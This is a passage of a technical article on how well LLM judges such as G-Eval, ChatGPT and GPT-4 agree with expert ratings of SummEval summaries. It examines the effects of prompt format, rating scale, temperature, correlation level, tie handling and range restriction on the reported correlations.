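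Chiang and Lee also report that the released fluency answers came from a prompt without evaluation steps, unlike the answers for the other aspects. The final paper lists a fluency tau of 0.455 for the full method and 0.431 for the version without steps. But 0.455 is very close to the value they calculated from the answers without steps, so the two results may be mislabelled, and the apparent benefit of the steps on fluency is doubtful.

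G-Eval's developers worked at Microsoft, which later published a revised version. *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts* describes prompts reworded to suit texts other than news and an improved program for extracting the score from the answer. It reports a mean rho of 0.516 for the GPT-4 version that could take in about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.496 for the 32,000-token version.

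The mean of 0.516 is close to 0.514 only because gains and losses on individual aspects happened to cancel out. Compared with the preprint, fluency rose from 0.455 to 0.540, while coherence fell from 0.582 to 0.514 and relevance from 0.547 to 0.490. The new mean is 0.02 below the corrected mean of 0.536.

The first row of Microsoft's table, which lists the original prompts and a mean of 0.514, is probably taken from the preprint rather than from a new replication. Every figure in it matches the preprint to the third decimal, including a mean that is inconsistent with the figures for the four aspects, whereas the means in the two new rows are correct. The row also names GPT-4's 0613 version, which dates from June 2023, but the preprint with these figures is from May. If so, Microsoft tested only revised prompts, with fluency still on a scale of 1 to 3.

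### Letting the model explain its rating

Chiang and Lee then ran their own experiments with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613), which was cheaper and easier to access than GPT-4. They kept the task description and definitions, corrected the fluency prompt, and changed only the evaluation steps and the answer format. The table shows Pearson's r over all 1,600 summaries, with the mean of the four aspects added.

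| Prompt for ChatGPT | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, score only (G-Eval's format) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 | 0.386 |
| No steps, score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.347 |
| No steps, free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| No steps, score and then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.498 |
| No steps, analysis and then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.524 |

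Adding the evaluation steps raised the correlation with human ratings on three aspects and lowered it on fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. Chiang and Lee saw little value in the steps, which they said often just paraphrase the instructions the model already has. Changing the form of the answer made a much bigger difference. On coherence, r rose from 0.450 with G-Eval's format to 0.635 when ChatGPT analysed the summary before rating it. Chiang and Lee calculated a lower r of 0.581 for GPT-4 from the released answers, but GPT-4 had to answer with a score only, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

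Thinking about the summary before rating it can't fully explain the improvement, because the correlation also rose when the model gave its score first and explained it afterward. The model had already written the score, so the explanation could not have affected it. With the free-answer prompt, ChatGPT mostly replied with just a number, as it did when told to give only a score, but its ratings agreed better with the experts' on every aspect except relevance.

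Chiang and Lee suggest that when a model has to explain its ratings, it gives ratings that are easier to explain, and that these tend to be closer to human ratings. They did not test this explanation. Their experiment does show that changing the prompt's wording can change the scores even when the kind of answer looks the same.

The benefit also depends on the correlation used. For relevance, analysing first raised Pearson's r from 0.403 to 0.444 but lowered summary-level tau from 0.327 to 0.305. Someone who mainly wanted to rank summaries of the same story would have little reason to prefer it for relevance.

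G-Eval's format was also more sensitive to changes in the prompt. When Chiang and Lee added a short paragraph before the task description telling ChatGPT to act as a professional and careful human evaluator, r on coherence dropped from 0.450 to 0.308 with G-Eval's format and from 0.635 to 0.589 with analysis first. A paragraph describing a helpful, polite and honest AI assistant instead gave 0.325 and 0.596, respectively. These runs averaged five answers per summary instead of 20, but Chiang and Lee found that the results changed little beyond five.

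### More instructions can make it worse

Gao and colleagues tested whether an earlier version of ChatGPT agreed better with human raters when given the raters' instructions. Adding definitions to a basic prompt left the mean summary-level rho almost unchanged (0.462 without them, 0.460 with them), because agreement rose on consistency (from 0.435 to 0.471) but fell on fluency (from 0.419 to 0.347).

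The next prompt added steps based on the instructions to the human raters: read the article carefully, read the summary, and rate it on the four aspects. The mean correlation fell to 0.396, and the correlation for consistency fell to 0.338. With the basic prompt plus only a general instruction to behave as a human annotator, the mean was 0.403.

The effect on the ranking of whole systems was far larger. With the basic prompt, rho for the systems' average scores was 0.833 for consistency and 0.901 for relevance. With definitions and steps added, it fell to -0.149 and -0.079, so a developer using the longer prompt could not have learned which system was more accurate.

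It is hard to see why a few harmless instructions would cause this drop. Averaging over 100 articles removes much of the random error in individual scores, so system-level correlations are usually higher than summary-level ones, as they are for the basic prompt. The longer prompt may have made ChatGPT consistently favour certain systems, or unusable answers, which the team treated as missing, may have been unevenly spread across systems. Gao and colleagues note the drop but do not explain it, and they ran each prompt only once, so the cause remains unknown.

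These tests and G-Eval's results conflict on what to include in the prompt. Definitions and a task description helped GPT-4 on every aspect, but definitions did not raise ChatGPT's average. Model-written steps helped GPT-4 slightly, while steps adapted from the human instructions hurt ChatGPT. The prompts also differed in other ways. For example, Gao's team had ChatGPT rate all four aspects in one answer.

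Asking a model to rate several aspects in one answer can distort its scores, according to *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024). When GPT-4 did this, it gave almost the same scores for coherence as for consistency, with a Pearson correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 agreed most with the experts on coherence when it rated coherence first (a tau of 0.400), and less when it rated it third or fourth (0.359 and 0.368).

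Stureborg and colleagues also left the article out of the prompt. GPT-3.5's mean tau fell from 0.291 to 0.213, a smaller drop than one would expect. The tau for relevance was still 0.183, even though nobody can tell whether a summary has picked the important content without seeing the article. The model was probably relying on features of the summary, such as its style, that correlate with the experts' relevance scores.

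### The rating scale and the temperature

Stureborg and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of rating scales, using Kendall's tau to measure GPT-4's agreement with human raters. They tested five scales, both with a single answer at temperature 0 and with the average of ten answers at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words. At 0 it always takes the most probable word, and at 1 it picks words in proportion to their probabilities. Each figure below is the mean tau over the four aspects.

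| Scale | One answer, temperature 0 | Average of ten answers, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, marked "weak" or "strong" | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5 in thirds of a point | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

The values range from 0.339 to 0.428. Ignoring ties, the lowest means ordering about 80 of an article's 120 summary pairs as the experts do, and the highest means about 86. The 0.089 difference is larger than GPT-4's lead over UniEval in the G-Eval paper, whichever version of the fluency figures one uses.

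A finer scale helps up to a point, partly because it produces fewer ties, but the number of available scores is not the only factor. The scale with words and the scale in thirds allow the same 13 values, since a "strong 4" counts as 4.33 and a "weak 4" as 3.67, yet their single-answer results differ by 0.044. On the scale of 1 to 100, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly stayed between 70 and 100, favoured round values such as 90 and 95, and almost never scored below 60, so much of the extra precision went unused.

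Averaging makes the choice of scale less important. The averaged results span 0.024 across the scales, compared with 0.089 for single answers. Averaging helps most on the coarse scale of 1 to 5, where it creates intermediate values, and lowers the result on the scale of 1 to 10. But the temperature changed along with the number of answers, so the table doesn't show the effect of either change alone.

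No single scale was best on all four measures. The 1-to-100 scale did best on coherence, the scale in thirds on consistency and fluency, and the 1-to-10 scale on relevance.

Studies disagree about the effect of temperature, possibly because they used different rating scales. Chiang and Lee found that lowering the temperature reduced agreement with human raters when using G-Eval's format. On coherence, r fell from 0.450 at a temperature of 1 to 0.394 at 0.7 and 0.356 at 0.3. Stureborg and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-3.5 when it rated without reasoning first, with agreement falling steadily as the temperature rose. Chiang and Lee used a scale of 1 to 5, where repeated answers at a low temperature are nearly identical, so their average stays close to a whole number. Stureborg's standard prompt used 1 to 10, which separates summaries better to begin with. On the scale of 1 to 5, Stureborg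 and colleagues also found higher agreement when they averaged answers at a higher temperature.

When GPT-3.5 reasoned before rating, its agreement with human raters rose sharply as the temperature increased to about 0.5, then levelled off or fell. Stureborg and colleagues suggest that randomness produces more varied explanations, whose errors partly cancel out when the scores are averaged. But a single answer without reasoning at a temperature of 0 did better than the best averaged result with reasoning.

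This only partly conflicts with Chiang and Lee's advice to have the model explain itself. Stureborg's published prompt has the model give its score first and then a rationale, which is one of the two formats Chiang and Lee recommend. The two studies disagree mainly about whether analysis should come before the score.

### The same scale with different numbers

Changing the labels on a five-point scale should make no difference. A judge that gives 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 should give 3 on a scale of 2 to 6, and such a uniform shift does not affect the correlation. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with G-Eval's prompt and several open models. These are the values of Spearman's rho for coherence:

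| Range | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.245 | 0.452 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.370 | 0.468 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.355 | 0.313 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.349 | 0.336 |

Qwen2.5-14B lost a third of its correlation with human ratings when the scale moved from 1–5 to 2–6. Llama-3.1-8B did worst on 2–6 but best on 3–7, an unusual range. The models seem to give particular digits more often, and a judge that gives most summaries the same score can't rank them well. On the 2–6 scale, the Llama models mostly answered 4, the middle, and the smaller Qwen models tended to answer 2, the bottom.

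Fujinuma's remedy, contrastive decoding, relies on smaller models from the same family having similar biases. It takes the main model's log probability for each possible answer and subtracts a weighted log probability from a small assistant model. A digit that both models give a high probability regardless of the summary loses some of its advantage. For Qwen2.5-14B, rho averaged over the four scoring ranges rose from 0.392 to 0.438. On the usual range of 1 to 5, however, rho rose only from 0.468 to 0.470, so for that model the method mainly recovers correlation lost by using other ranges.

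The result also depends on how unusable answers are scored. Fujinuma followed G-Eval in giving the lowest possible score whenever the program found no rating in the answer. About 98% of the answers from the smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, contained no usable rating, and its rho on the 1-to-5 scale was -0.056. Because the model so rarely gave a usable rating, this rho is almost no evidence of whether it can recognise a coherent summary.

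### Choosing the best prompt on the test data

A researcher has many settings to choose from and will naturally try several and report the best. If they use the same summaries to choose the prompt and to measure its correlation with human ratings, the reported correlation will tend to be too high.

A measured correlation differs from the value that unlimited articles would give by an error that depends on which 100 articles are in the dataset. The prompt with the highest measured correlation may be the best one, but it is also likely that the error raised its correlation. If ten prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measured correlation will be about 0.03 above the true value on average. With four prompts, it will be about 0.02 above.

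In practice the excess should be smaller, because all the prompts are tested on the same articles, and an easy set raises all their scores. If the prompts share three quarters of the error variance, the excess for ten prompts halves to about 0.015. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the largest effects in these studies, such as the rise from 0.450 to 0.635 on coherence. It could easily explain a lead of 0.01 or 0.02, about as much as G-Eval's evaluation steps added.

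The standard solution is to hold out some of the data. A researcher might compare prompts on 30 of SummEval's articles, pick the winner, and report its correlation on the other 70 only. The errors on those 70 articles did not influence the choice, so they are as likely to lower the result as to raise it. All 16 summaries of an article should stay on the same side of the split, or the researcher would be testing the prompt on stories used to select it. The estimate is less precise, with a standard error about 20% larger on 70 articles than on 100. Cross-validation avoids most of this loss by repeating the procedure with different groups of articles until each article has been held out once.

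Fujinuma chose among 24 combinations of settings using 10% of the articles and tested on the rest. In some cases the method failed. For Qwen2.5-7B with scores from 1 to 5, the chosen settings lowered rho from 0.370 to 0.356. Choosing the settings on the test articles would probably have turned up a combination that avoided this loss, and readers would not have learned that the method can lower the correlation.

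Liu and colleagues describe no separate data for developing G-Eval's prompts, so readers can't tell how many wordings they tried or how much selection contributed to their result. Chiang and Lee also compared their formats on the full dataset, so their figure of 0.635 is the best of several results on the same summaries. Explaining the rating also mostly helped on a second dataset, of dialogue responses, which supports their general advice. Gao and colleagues reported all four of their prompts, so readers can see how much the results varied.

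A held-out split of SummEval cannot show whether a prompt works for other systems and raters, because both parts contain summaries by the same 16 systems and ratings by the same three experts. To guard against this, Stureborg and colleagues chose their settings on SummEval and then tested them, without further tuning, on a different dataset, RoSE.

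## How averaging and ties change the coefficient

After choosing the model, prompt and scoring rule, a researcher must decide how to combine results across the 100 articles and how to handle tied summary scores. Neither decision changes the ratings, but the averaging method alone can nearly double the reported correlation.

### Summary, dataset and system level

Suppose N systems each summarise M articles (16 and 100 in SummEval). Write Xⱼ for the list of N human scores on article j, and Yⱼ for the judge's list. X and Y are the lists of all N × M scores, and X̄ and Ȳ are the lists of each system's average over the articles. With c standing for Pearson's r, Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, the three levels are:

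summary-level correlation = (1/M) Σⱼ c(Xⱼ, Yⱼ)

dataset-level correlation = c(X, Y)

system-level correlation = c(X̄, Ȳ)

The summary-level figure is therefore an average of several correlations, while the system-level figure is a single correlation between average scores. Papers use different names for these levels. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses "input level" for the summary level and "global level" for the dataset level, and Chiang and Lee call the summary level "document level".

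A small example shows how far the levels can diverge. Human raters give the summaries by systems A, B and C scores of 1, 2 and 3 on each of three articles, and a judge gives these scores:

| Article | A | B | C | Rho with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |

The summary-level rho is 0.67. The system-level rho is 1, because the judge's averages for A, B and C are in the same order as the human averages. The judge swapped a pair of summaries on two of the three articles, but it was a different pair each time, and neither swap changed the order of the averages.

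The dataset-level rho in this example is also 0.67. Now suppose the judge adds two points to all three summaries of article 2, so that they score 4, 3 and 5. The summary-level and system-level figures stay the same, but the dataset-level rho drops to 0.41, because the judge now rates the worst summary of article 2 above the best summary of article 1.

### The same ratings at three levels

Gao and colleagues published Spearman's rho at all three levels for ChatGPT and for ROUGE-1:

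| Aspect | ChatGPT, summary | ChatGPT, dataset | ChatGPT, system | ROUGE-1, summary | ROUGE-1, dataset | ROUGE-1, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.561 | 0.557 | 0.832 | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.506 |
| Consistency | 0.435 | 0.425 | 0.833 | 0.153 | 0.137 | 0.744 |
| Fluency | 0.419 | 0.410 | 0.889 | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.730 |
| Relevance | 0.433 | 0.445 | 0.901 | 0.326 | 0.302 | 0.744 |

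On consistency, ChatGPT's ratings correlate with human ratings at a rho of 0.435, 0.425 or 0.833, depending on the level. The highest figure is at the system level, where ROUGE-1 reaches 0.744. ChatGPT leads ROUGE-1 by only 0.089 there, compared with 0.282 at the summary level. A high system-level correlation is therefore poor evidence that a judge can tell an accurate summary of a story from an inaccurate one.

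Not every metric correlates better with human ratings at the system level. ROUGE-L has a rho of 0.111 on consistency at the summary level and 0.112 at the system level. The order of two metrics can also reverse. On consistency, the version of BARTScore with extra training on CNN/DailyMail correlates more strongly than the plain version at the summary level (0.367 vs. 0.299) but much less strongly at the system level (0.435 vs. 0.800).

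At the system level, ChatGPT's fluency ratings had a rho of 0.889 with the average of the three human experts, compared with 0.843 for one of those experts, whose own ratings are part of the average. With only 16 systems, that gap of 0.046 may well be due to chance. At the summary level, the same expert's correlation was much higher than ChatGPT's, at 0.847 compared with 0.419.

ChatGPT's summary-level and dataset-level figures are close on every aspect, so differences in its leniency between articles can't have mattered much. The two levels can differ much more on other data. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate how well replies in a dialogue dataset used the facts supplied with them. With G-Eval's format, Pearson's r was 0.311 over all the replies together but 0.685 when they computed it dialogue by dialogue. They prefer dataset-level r because having a single coefficient makes it easier to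 test whether two prompts differ significantly.

Gao, Hu and colleagues also compute a fourth figure that helps explain how ROUGE-1 can do so well at the system level. They correlate the metric's scores with the human ones separately for each system's outputs, then average the correlations over the systems. Across 30 sets of human ratings, covering summaries, translations, dialogue and other texts, ROUGE-1 averages -0.02 on this measure and 0.53 at the system level. It can tell better systems from worse ones to some extent, but it can't identify the better outputs of a single system. The corresponding averages for GPT-4 Turbo, when its score is the mean of ten answers on a scale of 1 to 5, are 0.36 and 0.92.

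Whether to use the system-level or summary-level correlation depends on what the metric is for. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) distinguishes two uses. The system-level correlation tests how well a metric supports the claim that one system is better than another, and the summary-level correlation tests how well it supports the claim that one summary of an article is better than another.

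But system-level figures are less stable. Gao, Hu and colleagues randomly split the articles in half 1,000 times. Each time, they ranked 32 metrics by their correlation with human ratings on each half and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. On SummEval, the average tau over the four aspects was 0.84 when they ranked the metrics by summary-level rho, 0.79 by dataset-level rho and 0.70 by system-level rho. A researcher who chooses between judges by system-level correlation is therefore more likely to choose a different one with a new set of articles.

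### Why errors cancel and biases do not

LLM judges may still be useful for comparing systems despite their low summary-level correlations. Stureborg and colleagues, citing another of their papers from 2024, say that even a weak correlation with human ratings can support confident comparisons between systems. They add that the correlation must be very high to trust the judge's score for an individual summary.

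Average scores over many articles rank two systems more reliably than scores on a single article. Suppose system B's summaries are better than system A's by 0.3 points on average. On a single article, the difference between the judge's two scores has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the judge scores B higher on only 58% of articles. Averaging over M independent articles divides the standard deviation by √M, so with 100 articles it falls to 0.15 and B gets the higher average 98% of the time.

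This works only if the errors are unrelated to the system. Suppose the judge also likes something about A's style and gives every summary by A an extra 0.4 points. The average difference is now 0.1 points in A's favour, and more articles only make the wrong answer more certain. The table shows how often the judge ranks B above A, assuming normally distributed differences:

| Articles | No bias | Bias of 0.4 points towards A |
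|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 47% |
| 25 | 84% | 37% |
| 100 | 98% | 25% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 9% |

LLM judges can favor predictable text more than human experts do. Stureborg and colleagues measured the perplexity of SummEval's summaries, which is lower when a language model finds the text more predictable. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 6.36 for those the experts scored 5. For summaries scored 2, the averages were 8.15 for GPT-4 and 6.80 for the experts. A system that writes in a predictable style could therefore receive higher scores from an LLM judge on every article.

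*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) estimates how much of older metrics' error on SummEval is bias. Wei and Jia resampled the data 10,000 times and checked how often each metric and the experts disagreed about which of two systems was better. For ROUGE-4, which counts four-word sequences, the error rate was 29.6%, and bias accounted for 29.4 percentage points of it. For SUPERT, the error rate was 39.0%, with 38.2 points from bias, so scoring more summaries would have barely reduced either metric's error.

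Wei and Jia did not test LLM judges, but ChatGPT's results suggest a similar problem. When Gao and colleagues added one sentence telling ChatGPT that it was a human annotator, its summary-level rho on consistency fell only from 0.435 to 0.414, but its system-level rho fell from 0.833 to 0.007. As with their longer prompt, the cause may be a bias towards certain systems or an uneven spread of unusable answers.

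The argument for weak judges therefore holds for random error, but a researcher can't tell from a summary-level correlation how large the biases are. Biases matter most when the systems are close in quality. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) estimates that ROUGE's correlation with human ratings is near zero in such cases.

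### How ties raise Kendall's tau

For data with ties, the usual variant of Kendall's tau is tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + H)(C + D + J)]

As before, C is the number of pairs that people and the judge order the same way, and D is the number they order in opposite ways. H is the number of pairs that only the people tie, and J is the number that only the judge ties. The formula leaves out pairs that both tie.

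Suppose people rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. Five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. If the judge instead gives the middle two the same score, five pairs agree, none disagree and one is tied, so tau-b is 5/√(5 × 6), or 0.91. The coefficient rises even though the judge still doesn't put the middle pair in the right order.

Tau would have been 1 if the judge had ordered the middle pair correctly, so the tie lowers tau by 0.09 compared with a correct ordering and raises it by 0.25 compared with a wrong one. In this example, a finer score raises tau on average only if the judge orders such a pair correctly at least 74% of the time, and judges are least likely to be right about close pairs.

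In the G-Eval preprint, GPT-4's mean tau fell from 0.446 with whole-number scores to 0.418 with the finer, averaged scores, while its mean rho rose from 0.502 to 0.514. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher tau to ties and warn against comparing it with the values for other metrics.

Ties can also raise rho, which goes from 0.80 to 0.95 in the example with four summaries. But over many summaries, coarse scores usually lower rho more than they lower tau-b. Suppose human and judge scores follow a normal distribution with an r of 0.5. If the judge's scores are reduced to two values, one for the upper half and one for the lower, rho falls from 0.48 to 0.40, while tau-b falls by less than 0.01.

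Gao, Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in real ratings. They had GPT-4 Turbo score SummEval's summaries up to ten times and averaged more and more of the scores, which increases the number of possible values. At the summary and dataset levels, r and rho rose but tau hardly moved. The system-level coefficients hardly moved either. The researchers had expected every coefficient to rise, at least until the judge had as many possible scores as the human panel. On this evidence, tau is a poor measure for deciding whether averaging repeated answers is worth the extra queries.

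Ties may also have affected Stureborg and colleagues' comparison of rating scales. If they measured agreement with tau-b, the default in common software, some of the drop they found when averaging ten answers on the 1 to 10 scale could come from fewer ties rather than worse ratings.

### Ties in the human scores

The experts' scores also contain many ties. Three people rating from 1 to 5 can produce only 13 different averages, and on some aspects most summaries get the highest one. According to Gao, Hu and colleagues, 67% of summary pairs tie on consistency and 53% on fluency, compared with 13% on relevance and 10% on coherence.

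A judge that gives finer scores is bound to be penalized on pairs that the experts tied. Suppose the experts give 13 of an article's 16 summaries a 5 for consistency and give the other three different, lower scores. The 13 form 78 tied pairs, which leaves 42 pairs with an order. A judge whose scores are averages or probabilities will almost never give all 13 exactly the same score. If it has no ties, then even with all 42 ordered pairs right, its tau-b is 42/√(120 × 42), or 0.59, and its rho is at most 0.68. A judge that uses whole numbers and gives all 13 a 5 can reach 1 on both.

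The same reasoning helps explain why whole-number scores raised GPT-4's tau more on some dimensions than others in the G-Eval preprint. The gain was 0.034 on consistency, where the experts tie most often, but only 0.015 on coherence and 0.011 on relevance.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) proposes giving judges credit for tying pairs that human raters also tied. The paper is about machine translation, where the same problem arises because many translations contain no errors. It replaces tau with pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that a judge either ranks in the same order as the human raters or ties when they do.

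In one example, six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, getting only one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, missing all six ties. The two metrics have nearly the same tau-b, 0.78 and 0.77, but their pairwise accuracies are 0.93 and 0.60.

Judges that give finely graded scores rarely produce ties, so accuracy alone would be unfair to them. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step called tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than some threshold. They try the possible thresholds and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy.

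In a comparison of 18 metrics on English–German translations, including a baseline that ties every pair, a GPT-4 judge's rank depended heavily on the statistic. The judge ranked first by tau-b, sixth by calibrated accuracy, and fifteenth by an older version of tau that counts each of the judge's ties as a mistake.

Accuracy also has weaknesses. In that comparison, the baseline scored 0.534 and the best metric only 0.605. On SummEval's consistency ratings, a judge that gave every summary the same score would be right on about 67% of pairs, so an accuracy of 0.7 would be only slightly better.

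The threshold also comes from the data used to rank the metrics. Deutsch and colleagues argue that this treats all metrics equally. When they took the threshold for one metric from another year's data, its accuracy changed by only about 2% on English–German. The threshold did not carry over for Chinese–English, probably because ties in the human ratings were much more common in one year (41%) than in the other (23%).

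Gao, Hu and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about applying the method to ratings from 1 to 5. The translation scores come from detailed counts of errors, so a tie between them is fairly good evidence of equal quality. Two summaries that both average 4 for coherence may still differ in ways a five-point scale is too coarse to record, so a judge that scores them differently isn't necessarily wrong.

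### Articles on which every summary ties

If people give all the summaries of an article the same score, the denominators of r, rho and tau-b are zero, so the coefficients are undefined. This happens for four of SummEval's articles on consistency and two on fluency. Counting these undefined coefficients as zero instead of leaving the articles out lowers every judge's summary-level result by the same proportion.

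The coefficient is also undefined when the judge gives all the summaries of an article the same score. This can distort comparisons more, because the average then leaves out different articles for each judge. Suppose a judge's rho would be 0.2 on each of 20 difficult articles and 0.5 on each of the other 76, an average of 0.44. If the judge rounds its scores so coarsely that all the summaries of each difficult article tie, those 20 articles are left out and the average rises to 0.50.

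Deutsch and colleagues found that averaging over different sets of segments changed the order of two metrics in the English–German comparison. MaTESe had an average tau-b of 0.281 over 773 source segments, and Metric-X had 0.270 over 1,133. When both were averaged over the same 773 segments, Metric-X was ahead with 0.296.

Counting an article as zero when its correlation is undefined would remove the incentive to tie everything, but it would also penalise a judge that correctly found no difference between the summaries. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because it always has a value. In practice, a dataset-level correlation avoids it too. It keeps every article and gives the judge credit for rating all 16 summaries of a story as accurate when they are.

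## How the choice of summaries affects agreement

A judge's correlation with human raters also depends on the summaries being rated. If half the summaries are garbled and half are competent, almost any judge will put most of them in the right order. The same judge, making errors of the same size, will have a much lower correlation if all the summaries are competent. SummEval includes summaries from strong systems such as BART and from much weaker ones, so its correlations partly reflect that range of quality.

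### Range restriction

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Suppose the judge's score follows the human score along a straight line, plus an error that has nothing to do with the human score. Choosing summaries with more similar human scores shrinks the part of the judge's variance that follows those scores, but leaves the error as it was. Let r be the correlation over the full set, and let u be the standard deviation of the human scores in the narrower set divided by that in the full set. The correlation in the narrower set is then

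r′ = ur / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

Choosing summaries whose human scores vary half as much lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.28, even if the judge is as accurate on each summary as before. At a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of the variance in the judge's scores follows the human scores and three quarters is error, a ratio of 1 to 3. Halving the standard deviation of the human scores divides the first part by four and leaves the error unchanged, so the ratio becomes 0.25 to 3. The human scores then account for 7.7% of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of that share, 0.28.

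By the same formula, doubling the spread by adding some terrible summaries and some excellent ones would raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.76. The formula applies to Pearson's r and assumes that the judge's errors are equally large for good and bad summaries. SummEval's human scores cluster at 5, which makes that assumption less plausible, so the formula gives only a rough estimate there.

On SummEval, ChatGPT's agreement with human experts about consistency falls when the weaker systems are left out, even though its ratings stay the same. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, by Chenhui Shen and colleagues, reports the average consistency scores that the experts and ChatGPT gave each of the 12 abstractive systems. The Pearson correlation between these averages is 0.97 across all 12 systems. It falls to 0.79 without the two weakest, which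 the experts scored 3.27 and 3.40, and to 0.25 among the seven best, which the experts scored between 4.82 and 4.96.

### The debate over older metrics

*Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) raised the problem before LLM judges existed. At the time, researchers tested metrics on human ratings from summarisation contests held in 2008 and 2009, but newer systems wrote better summaries than most of the contestants had. Nobody had rated summaries of this higher quality, so Peyrard compared five automatic metrics with one another. An optimisation program produced about 1,760 summaries per topic, ranging from random sentences to the highest-scoring summaries it could find for each metric.

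Peyrard found that ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L ranked the full set of summaries similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71. Among the summaries that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric, tau was -0.19. Metrics that rank the same summaries differently can't all agree with human raters, so Peyrard called for human ratings of good summaries.

Peyrard rejected range restriction as the explanation because the contest summaries covered less of the scoring range than the top group did (35% versus 38%), yet the same two metrics had a tau of 0.53 on them.

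Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the metrics disagreed in any narrow range of scores and not especially on good summaries. They generated about 419 summaries for each of some 11,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and divided each article's scoring range into three equal parts. Tau between BERTScore and ROUGE-1 was 0.72 over the full range, but 0.38 in the lowest third, 0.45 in the middle third and 0.40 in the top third.

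Peyrard's negative correlations may come from the rule used to select summaries. A summary entered the top group by beating the baseline on any one metric, so a summary with a poor ROUGE-2 score had to do well on another metric. This kind of rule produces a negative correlation even between unrelated scores. Range restriction doesn't explain the negative correlations, because it weakens a correlation without reversing it.

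Neither study had people rate the good summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) did so for 25 recent systems in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*. When they combined extractive and abstractive systems and kept only the best, every metric's correlation with the human scores fell. But ROUGE-2's correlation stayed high within each type. This may be because their crowdworkers checked which facts from the reference summary each system had included, and ROUGE measures something similar.

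Deutsch and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on system-level correlations, looked at pairs of systems instead. They had found from a survey of recent papers that a new system typically beat its predecessor by about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail, so they calculated tau only over pairs of SummEval systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by at most 0.5. ROUGE-1's tau with the experts' relevance ratings fell from 0.45 over all 120 pairs to 0.08 over these close pairs, which were a fifth of the total. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered about 13 of the 24 close pairs as the experts did. BERTScore's tau fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the fifth that it scored most alike, which means that it ordered about 17 of those 24 as the experts did.

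Deutsch and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few pairs. They doubt that the existing human ratings can separate such similar systems either. They recommend asking people to compare similar systems directly rather than collecting more ratings of systems that differ widely.

### Telling close systems apart

Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on ChatGPT and GPT-4, using all 66 pairs of the 12 abstractive systems. For each article, they gave one point to the system whose summary the judge scored higher, or half a point to each system if the scores tied. The system with more points over the 100 articles was the judge's choice, and they checked whether the experts' scores led to the same choice.

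They also ranked the systems by their average human score over all four aspects and paired each with the next, which gave 11 close pairs. The table shows the number of correct choices, averaged over the aspects.

| Judge or metric | All 66 pairs | 11 closest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.75 | 3.75 |
| BARTScore, trained on CNN/DailyMail and paraphrases | 51.5 | 7.0 |
| ChatGPT, reason and then score | 58.5 | 7.0 |
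| ChatGPT, choice of five described scores | 57.0 | 6.75 |
| ChatGPT, two summaries side by side | – | 6.5 |
| GPT-4, reason and then score | 56.0 | 6.75 |

ChatGPT chose correctly for 89% of all summary pairs but only 64% of the close ones, where it no longer outperformed BARTScore. Showing ChatGPT both summaries at once did not help, and GPT-4 did no better.

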